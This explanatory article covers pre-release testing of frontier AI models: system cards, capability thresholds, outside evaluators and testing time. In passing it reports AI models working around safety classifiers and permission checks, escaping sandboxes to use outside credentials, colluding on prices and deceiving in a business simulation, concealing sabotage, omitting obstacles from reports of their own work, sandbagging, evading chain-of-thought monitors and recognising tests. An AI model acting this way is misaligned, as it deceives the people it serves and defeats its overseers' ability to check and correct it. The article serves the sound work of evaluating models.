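# Testing frontier AI models before release: what it involves and how its quality grows with effort

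## What is tested before a model is released, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers release new versions in quick succession. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Before each release, the developer tests the new model, usually with help from a few outside organisations. The developer then fixes the problems it can, tests again, and decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what protections.

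Testing matters more for AI models than for ordinary software because nobody writes a model's abilities or habits line by line. They emerge from training, and developers cannot yet predict them well from the training plan. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes capability prediction as still a nascent science. Testing also matters because people can use the same ability to help or to harm. A model that finds security flaws for the people who maintain a program can also find them for a criminal, and a public release makes the model available to both.

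### From training to a release candidate

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a small unit of text, often part of a word) across a very large body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as pretraining data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls "snapshots". The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer proposes to release, together with its safeguards.

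Developers run some tests during pretraining. They can measure perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts the next token, on scientific or technical text. Lower perplexity suggests a better grasp of the subject. They can also run benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), although some of these reveal little before post-training. The Frontier Model Forum describes such measurements as leading indicators. If a score improves far beyond the trend from earlier model generations, the developer may immediately start closer testing and tighten security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly poor score is also worth investigating, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

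The timing of a test depends on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires a widely available model, so a developer can test for it close to release. Two other risks call for earlier tests, because a model that acts on its own could do something unforeseen inside the company, and a sophisticated thief could steal the trained model before anyone outside has used it.

Testing is heaviest during and after post-training, and it covers more than one version of the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several checkpoints with full safety training, several "helpful-only" checkpoints with that training and other safeguards removed, and the final candidate. Testers use the helpful-only versions to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a model declines to explain a laboratory procedure, testers can't tell whether it knows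 the procedure, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

Early test results may not apply to the released model, because the model keeps changing after the tests. Some developers test an earlier checkpoint thoroughly, then use automated measurements to confirm that the release candidate is still close to it, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable. Anthropic therefore reports results from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. Developers can also gather evidence from internal deployment, in which staff use the model for their own work, often before its public release. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

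### Four questions about a new model

Testers try to find out four things:

- What can the model do? Anthropic set Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and it found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
- How does it tend to behave? In more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), the same model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, against 21% for its predecessor.
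- Do its safeguards hold? Anthropic and outside testers attacked the protections on Fable 5.1 and, Anthropic reports, found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) of critical severity.
- Is it a better product? In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company advertises output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, at a lower price.

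The answers to these questions can differ, so testers need to keep the questions separate. Most of the sandbox scenarios had no solution except escape, so a low figure there reflects both whether the model tried to escape and whether it could. Anthropic separated ability from safeguards when it tested Claude Opus 5 on online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed to run such a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. Either result alone would have been reassuring, but only the first would still be reassuring if users were expected to get around the refusals.

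There is a trade-off between safeguards and product quality. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would stop weapon-makers, but it would also make the model useless to biologists. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Help Net Security reports that the company counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 and maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocks can simply be counted, but the evidence for robustness depends on how hard testers tried to break the safeguards.

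### Test, fix, retest, decide

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before the release decision. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, whose system card appeared in November 2026, went through one such round. Tests showed that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, which is called a regression, and OpenAI adjusted the boundary between the high-risk requests the models answer and those they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly but judges that the change only partly solved the problem. A fix can also break something that worked before, so a second round of tests has to cover more than the original fault.

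To help decide whether to release a model, developers use a safety framework, a written policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The level that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers set thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the scores. Once a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks list the safeguards the developer must have in place, while others call for a second assessment of the risk with the safeguards switched on.

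To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers commonly start with the test that takes the least effort and go further only if the result is inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first step a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer judged safe to release, testing can stop. A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill, such as practical laboratory technique, whose absence specialists believe now prevents serious harm. A threat simulation is the most direct method and takes the most effort. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without it, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

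Test results seldom determine the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which the people who decide are separate from the testers, have the authority to stop a release or a training run, and formally accept any remaining risk. Anthropic found increases in some unwanted behaviour in Opus 4.6, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but concluded that none of it was serious enough to affect deployment. Developers can also limit who gets access to a model or vary its safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards, the looser one for vetted organisations. OpenAI showed the US government what the GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

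The developer then publishes a system card, a document that reports its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, safeguards, and capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A developer may amend a card after release, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra on September 22 and 29, 2026. The card is most outsiders' main record of what the developer did, although evaluators told NPR that cards often give few details of how the developer got its results.

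### Who does the testing

Developers do most pre-release testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and most large developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. In-house testers have the fullest access and the most time, but they work for a company that wants to release the model.

Government institutes test models independently and, in some fields, with secret information. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, for effects on society, for autonomous action and for the strength of safeguards. As a state body, it can use national security information in its tests. It does not certify models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute said the science was too new for anyone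 to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding and began joint testing before they dropped "safety" from their names.

Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a nonprofit whose initials stand for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies how much work models can do on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research, based in London, focuses on deception and on models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. NPR cites an estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. No law requires developers to use them, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, so evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that its work with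 unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

### What counts as effort, and what counts as quality

People who ask for "more testing" may have quite different things in mind. Effort here means five quantities, which a tester can increase separately:

- Calendar time is the number of days between receiving a model and having to report on it. The AI Security Institute reckons on a few days to run its light, automated tests and several weeks for its most thorough ones.
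- Expert labour is the working time of specialists, such as virologists or security researchers, who write tasks, probe the model and judge its answers.
- The number of test cases is the count of separate questions, tasks or scenarios, along with any repeat attempts.
- Inference compute is the computing that the model uses while it works on a task, often counted in tokens. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses additional computing in parallel, and OpenAI tests it separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk.
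- Depth of access is how much of the model and its surroundings a tester can see or alter. The range runs from the public interface, through helpful-only versions, to the position of an embedded evaluator, an outsider working inside the company with access closer to that of its staff.

More time does not always make up for limited access. A tester who has a month but only the public interface may still fail to discover what the model can do when it no longer refuses requests.

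The quality of testing depends on coverage, precision and full elicitation. Coverage is the share of relevant dangers and situations that the tests reach. It matters because a model's performance is uneven. The AI Security Institute found that results could vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Precision is how narrowly the tests can estimate a number, such as a success rate, given the chance variation in any sample. Full elicitation means that testers have drawn out the most the model can do, through better prompts, software tools, more computing power or further training. The institute has acknowledged that its own methods had a long way to go before it could claim to have done this.

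Realism is how closely the test resembles actual use. It suffers when a model recognises a test and may behave differently as a result. Outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those from other recent Claude models. The last part is usefulness to the release decision. A test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns produced a score in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores had bunched near the top, and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, so the test did not establish whether the model had reached that threshold.

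Improving one aspect of a test's quality does not necessarily improve another. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 biology questions correctly. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. With 2,000 questions from the same pool, it shrinks to about two points, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The estimate is much more precise, but the test is no more realistic. It still leaves out what happens when a novice in a laboratory misunderstands an answer, spoils an experiment and asks the model what went wrong.

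The AI Security Institute likewise says that its automated tests cover many topics efficiently but do not mirror real-world use. Its expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards, is more natural and open-ended. This takes so much human effort that the experts usually try each scenario only once, which gives little idea of how often the same result would recur.

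## What system cards show about the tests and the work behind them

System cards are the first place to look for evidence of how much work testers did before a release. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. Its executive summary gives Anthropic's conclusions on biology and chemistry, AI research, cyberattacks, misuse and the model's behaviour as an agent, but rarely the number of tasks, attempts or people behind each one. Some of the published figures come from an outside tester, the launch announcement and the press.

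### What Anthropic tested in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has one threshold for help with making existing biological or chemical weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making new ones (CB-2). It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases this largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Opus 5.5 closely resembled across the tests. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on work testers did on the earlier model.

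Anthropic's older cards show what a set of biology tests can contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a review of seven AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists more than ten tests from the card for Claude Opus 4. They fall into three groups by the kind of work they take:

- Question sets cover knowledge about bioweapons, practical virology (with images as well as text) and general biology research. Once someone has written the questions, a computer can put them to each new model at little extra cost in labour.
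- Longer tasks have the model work through virology problems, do short pieces of computational biology, or try to get DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. These take more computing, and the answers are harder to mark.
- Tests with people include a trial of how much the model helps someone acquire a bioweapon, and red teaming by specialists from the consultancy Deloitte. These need fresh human time for every model tested.

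The number of tests in a system card is a poor measure of the effort behind them, because one trial with human participants may take more work than all the question sets combined.

For AI research, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace its own scientists and engineers, and whether AI has already doubled the company's pace of development. It answers no to both, because it judges Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its researchers, and its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI. Testers can't answer the second question by giving the model tasks. They need records of the company's work over months and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff or computing, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement.

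METR (2026) examined the same subject as an outside evaluator, using five tasks and ten business days of access to the model through its API (the interface programs use to send it requests). One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested the model's reasoning with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. In its summary, Anthropic describes outside testing as consistent with its own conclusion. METR's evaluation offers only limited support for that conclusion, because METR called it preliminary and did not set out to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

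Mowshowitz made a related objection two months earlier in *Claude Opus 5*. He wrote that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were fully saturated, so the company was relying on general impressions instead, and he saw no sign of a remedy. If nearly every recent model gets close to full marks on a test, repeating it adds almost no information.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyberattack test in the card, but that nothing suggests it can develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic considers the model's safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. It still chose a wider safety margin for now because of the model's capabilities, while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block.

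To check for misuse in ordinary conversation, Anthropic ran its standard tests on its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Some tests present a single request, and others run over several turns because a person can approach a forbidden subject gradually. On single requests, the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Averaging all these tests into one score would have hidden those differences.

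Agent safety concerns what a model does when it uses software tools to do a task. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in settings where the model operates a computer. These tests ran without the additional safeguards that the company applies in its products. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. The finished product may stop more of these malicious requests, because its classifiers may block some that the model itself would accept. The tests also covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them.

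The last area is alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends when nobody has asked it to do harm. The main test is an automated audit, which a later section examines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's most comprehensive alignment test and mentions thousands of simulated scenarios. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number at roughly 2,000. For this release, Anthropic also added longer tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks. The only honest response to an impossible task is to report failure, so testers can see whether the model instead fakes an answer or breaks a rule to get one.

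### Why some tests use a helpful-only version

One of the agent tests measured how well a model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic ran it on a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5, which had reduced safety training. The variant scored above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

A calculation shows why the choice of version matters so much. Suppose that a helpful-only model can complete 40% of a set of harmful tasks, that the fully trained model refuses 90% of such requests, and that classifiers stop 95% of those it accepts. If the three steps are independent, a harmful request succeeds 0.2% of the time (40% × 10% × 5%). A phrasing that prevents the refusals would raise this figure tenfold, to 2%. If the same phrasing also got past the classifiers, the figure would rise to 40%, the same as for the helpful-only model.

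The helpful-only score therefore estimates the harm possible if every protection failed, and the score with all safeguards on estimates the harm ordinary requests would produce. A test of the fully trained model without classifiers, like those in Claude Code, falls between them. All three are reasonable to measure, but a reader who doesn't know which version produced a number can misinterpret it by a factor of 200 in this example.

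The helpful-only score is an upper limit on what users could get from the model only if testers have elicited its full ability. Even with refusals removed, the model may still do much less in tests than a determined user could get it to do if testers don't give it good tools, enough computing power and skilful prompts.

### OpenAI's and Google's documents

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers two models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, and gives separate conclusions for each. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, OpenAI placed both models at its Critical level for cybersecurity and at High, the level below, for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, and it was the first model at that level that OpenAI released to the public. A test of one model in a shared card is not automatically evidence about the other.

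The card also reports on behaviour. OpenAI measured whether the models describe their own work honestly, and found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. It also looked for signs of evaluation awareness, and tested whether a model could get past a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI relies on such monitors to catch misbehaviour, so this last test checks one of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it.

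On the biology tests in the card, the models did slightly worse than before on those for OpenAI's High level and slightly better, on balance, on those for Critical. The small drop on the High tests might mean that the models are a little less capable. Mowshowitz worries that it might instead reflect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, although he says this is more a general concern than a conclusion from these scores. More questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not show which explanation is right.

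In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI notes that results come from offline tests unless it says otherwise, so they describe the model away from live users. Where OpenAI does not test GPT-5.5 Pro separately, it treats the results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide. This saves a great deal of testing, but it means that some statements about Pro are inferred from results obtained with less computing power.

Google divides the information between two kinds of document. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as simple, structured overviews, and its *Model cards* list includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. For frontier models, the company publishes full results and plans for safeguards in separate safety reports, which the cards summarise. One such report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), uses a framework with four areas of risk: chemical, biological,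 radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also includes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment. Comparing only Google's model card with Anthropic's system card means comparing a summary with a full report, so page counts are a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

### The figures on effort

There are few public figures on testing effort, and they measure different things. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 evaluation transcripts from four versions of the model: two partly trained snapshots, the final version and a further variant. Mowshowitz quotes the figure in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The news site NeuronFeed reports that close to 200 outside partners helped test GPT-5.5 before release. The table lists these figures alongside those for Opus 5.5 and the two other recent models.

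| Model | Figure | Source | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, alignment | About 2,000 scenarios | Franzen | Length of each scenario, number of repeats, staff hours, computing |
| Claude Opus 5.5, AI research | Five tasks; access over ten business days | METR | Number of testers, hours worked, attempts per task, computing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000 transcripts from four versions | Mowshowitz | Who or what reviewed them, and for how long |
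| GPT-5.5 | Close to 200 outside partners | NeuronFeed | What each partner tested, hours worked |
| GPT-6.2 | None known | – | All of the above |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None known | – | All of the above |

Where the entry is "None known", the developer may still have published a figure deep in a long document. But none of the four known figures gives staff hours, expert hours or computing, which a reader would need to work out what the testing cost.

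The available figures can't easily substitute for those quantities. METR's ten business days are calendar time, which would amount to about 160 hours of work for two people working full time and about 800 for ten. A scenario in an automated audit may be a short exchange or a long agent task, so the computing it takes varies. The figure of 200 partners is even harder to interpret, because a company that tries a model on its own documents and a laboratory that searches for dangerous abilities each count as one partner.

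Developers already track computing closely when they advertise their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, at less than a third of the cost. It also reports 22% fewer output tokens on OpenAI's own test of long office projects. The same information about tests for dangerous capabilities would help readers judge elicitation, because a low score from a model with a small token budget is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that had ample computing and whose score had stopped improving.

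### Longer cards

Anthropic's system cards grew by more than half in about five months. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages in November 2025, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The card for Opus 4.6 had 212 in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), and the one for Opus 4.7 had 232 that April. OpenAI has not kept pace, and in his commentary on GPT-5.5, Mowshowitz calls that model's card stingy next to Anthropic's.

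Some of the added length is useful, because a score doesn't show how a model earned it. Opus 4.6 made $8,017 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, against a previous best of $5,478. This is a clear improvement in planning, but *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* also points out that the model fixed prices with competitors, used deception and made false claims to win.

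A written account can also reveal a fault in the test. In one benchmark, Opus 4.5 played an airline agent and was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy booking, because the airline's rules forbid it. As dave.engineer recounts from Anthropic's announcement, the model found a legitimate way around the rule by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flight. Someone who saw only the benchmark score could mistake this helpful solution for an error.

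A system card's length is still a poor measure of the testing behind it. Its pages may contain new experiments, fuller descriptions of old ones, long transcripts or comparisons with earlier models, which require very different amounts of work. A team could also run an expensive trial with human participants and describe it in two pages.

### What reviews of disclosure found

In the July 2025 edition of its assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked at both the number of tests and the detail in developers' reports. It credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on chemical and biological tests, and Google with a moderate level for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had disclosed no such tests for its R1 model. These ratings are more than a year old, and the developers have since replaced the models, but they show how widely practice varied among companies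 whose models were all on general release.

The institute also recorded whether a report included baselines, which are scores from people or other models on the same test. Without one, a result such as 60% on a virology test is hard to interpret. The model may be able to give expert help if trained virologists average 30%, but it probably can't replace them on those questions if they average 90%. Human baselines also require expert labour, so including them is one of the few visible signs of the work behind a score.

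In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a more systematic standard for reporting evaluations, starting with those in chemistry and biology. Under STREAM, developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. Opus 5.5's executive summary covers the last of these best, explaining that the model's remaining weaknesses kept it below CB-2, but it gives almost no detail on how testers ran the biology tests. A standard like this would give readers the details they need to recognise a poor test, though it can't improve the test itself.

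*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review on a personal site, starts from the decision to release a model. It covers documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from GPT-4's system card to Meta's report on Muse Spark. It looks for a continuous argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the review argues, a document may be candid and detailed but still give readers a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly trace to evidence.

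### What a card leaves out

A system card is good evidence that a developer ran the tests it describes, but much weaker evidence about tests it does not mention. Anthropic limits its claim that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds two earlier models in cybersecurity to the evaluations "we report in this system card", and it qualifies its claim about prompt injection in a similar way. There may be no other results, but a reader cannot tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and left it out.

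Some models have no card of their own. The card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google said at the time that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. An AI governance expert objected that this could leave out versions trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which may behave quite differently from the original model.

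System cards also don't always name the outside testers. Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design when it released Opus 5.5, but Google did not name those who tested Gemini 3. According to a complaint on Mowshowitz's blog, named testers could at least confirm the basic facts that the company reports.

Total cost is also difficult to work out because much of the work belongs to no single release. OpenAI continually sets teams of its strongest models to break out of the closed environments in which it trains new ones, to check whether its containment still holds. This work protects every model in training, so it would make little sense to count all of it in one model's card. Anthropic likewise publishes separate risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. In them, it describes its system cards as analysing only some dimensions of risk, and the Opus 5.5 card refers readers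 to the August 2026 report for the full assessment of alignment risk.

Developers' amendments to published cards can matter too. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to identify which tests it had built after training. This affects how much weight a good result deserves, since a model may do well on a familiar kind of test without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Readers of the original card saw the same scores without these reasons for caution.

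The hardest thing for outsiders to learn is how the results affected the release decision. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. By OpenAI's account, its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. From this, readers can learn who can examine the evidence, but not which result would have stopped a particular release or whether anyone involved argued for a delay.

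## How much time and access outside testers get

Developers rarely publish how many hours their own staff spend testing a model, but they and their outside testers sometimes give the dates of outside work. These dates are the closest thing to a public record of testing effort over several years. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists many of them. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it and made corrections, so an entry is more reliable where an original document confirms it.

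The original documents confirm three of the entries. OpenAI (2025) reports in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days, and in the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work lasted 15 days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of work by four private red-teaming organisations, beginning on June 3. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test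 Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

| Release | Model | Outside tester | Period | What the period covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Access | miclchen |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | 1 week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Access | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Work | OpenAI; miclchen |
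| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | Work | miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute; Apollo | Less than a week each | Time to evaluate | Charnock and colleagues |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | Work | miclchen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days | Work | miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days | Unclear | miclchen |
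| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Access | SecureBio |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Four red-teaming organisations | More than a month | Tests of safeguards only | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK institute | None before release | – | Ticong |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | Access | METR |

The table does not show a general decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. The institute had no time with Mythos 5.1 before release, although it ran simulated network attacks with Claude Opus 5 that summer.

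Undisclosed testing periods could bias the table in either direction. Testers who felt rushed have a reason to mention how short their period was, which would make short periods look more common than they are. Developers have more reason to publish long periods than short ones, which would have the opposite effect. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives the length of the month-long red teaming but no period for METR, Apollo, SecureBio or the security company Irregular, which also tested the model.

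### Days of access and hours of work

A tester may have access to a model for much longer than anyone spends working with it. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays. In that time, three specialists in virology and microbiology spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model, or roughly one working day each. Most of the remaining testing was automated. SecureBio asked the model each of the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times, collecting at least 3,220 answers.

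OpenAI's figure for o3 is 15 days, while METR, as miclchen quotes it, gave three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them.

Staffing also varies. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran a one-week live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding flaws. A week-long bounty with hundreds of participants could involve more labour than a month of work by a small team. When Charnock and colleagues discuss the benefits of longer testing periods, they assume constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours. Readers can't check that assumption without staff numbers.

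Technical limits can also reduce how much testing fits into a period. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, researchers complain that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Suppose four testers equally share a connection that handles two million tokens a minute, and one attempt at a long task uses ten million. Each tester gets half a million tokens a minute, so an attempt takes 20 minutes. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would take about 14 days running nonstop, compared with three and a half days for a tester with sole use of the connection.

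### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised specialised misuse tests, which require training the model further on custom data, but had run them only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it later changed.

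OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It added that no common standard requires tests that involve further training, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods.

The public record supports part of each account. METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, far less than six months but twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. The six months for GPT-4 are also hard to compare with later periods. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe that model about seven months before its release but, as miclchen notes, did not state how long they had access.

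Automation addresses the complaint only for tests that already exist. Specialists still need time to work out what a new model might do that those tests would miss. METR faced a similar limit when it tested o3. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR says it did the evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

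In July 2026, some testers made similar complaints to Axios, saying they now had far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the short periods and limited access on testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. These accounts come from people who would benefit from more time, and Axios gives no figures for particular models. But they are consistent with the ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5 that September, half the period that two published standards recommend.

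### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of limited time restricting the evidence. According to miclchen's account of the system card, Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest. It chose not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

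Apollo's reason concerns the design of new experiments. It could presumably have run its existing tests in the time available, but those tests may not have been informative enough. Charnock and colleagues note that after testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months earlier, Apollo had said the model's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, repeating that test will not show how it behaves otherwise.

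Apollo's decision means it made no formal finding, good or bad. A reader who sees only that Apollo had access to the model before release could easily take that access as reassurance. A formal assessment based on unsuitable tests would have been even more misleading.

### The 20-day benchmark

Two documents from 2025 recommend a minimum of 20 business days for testing, though they apply it to different cases. An appendix to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, describes this minimum as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, testers often need at least 20 business days to assess "substantially novel systems", so a test of a minor update could be shorter.

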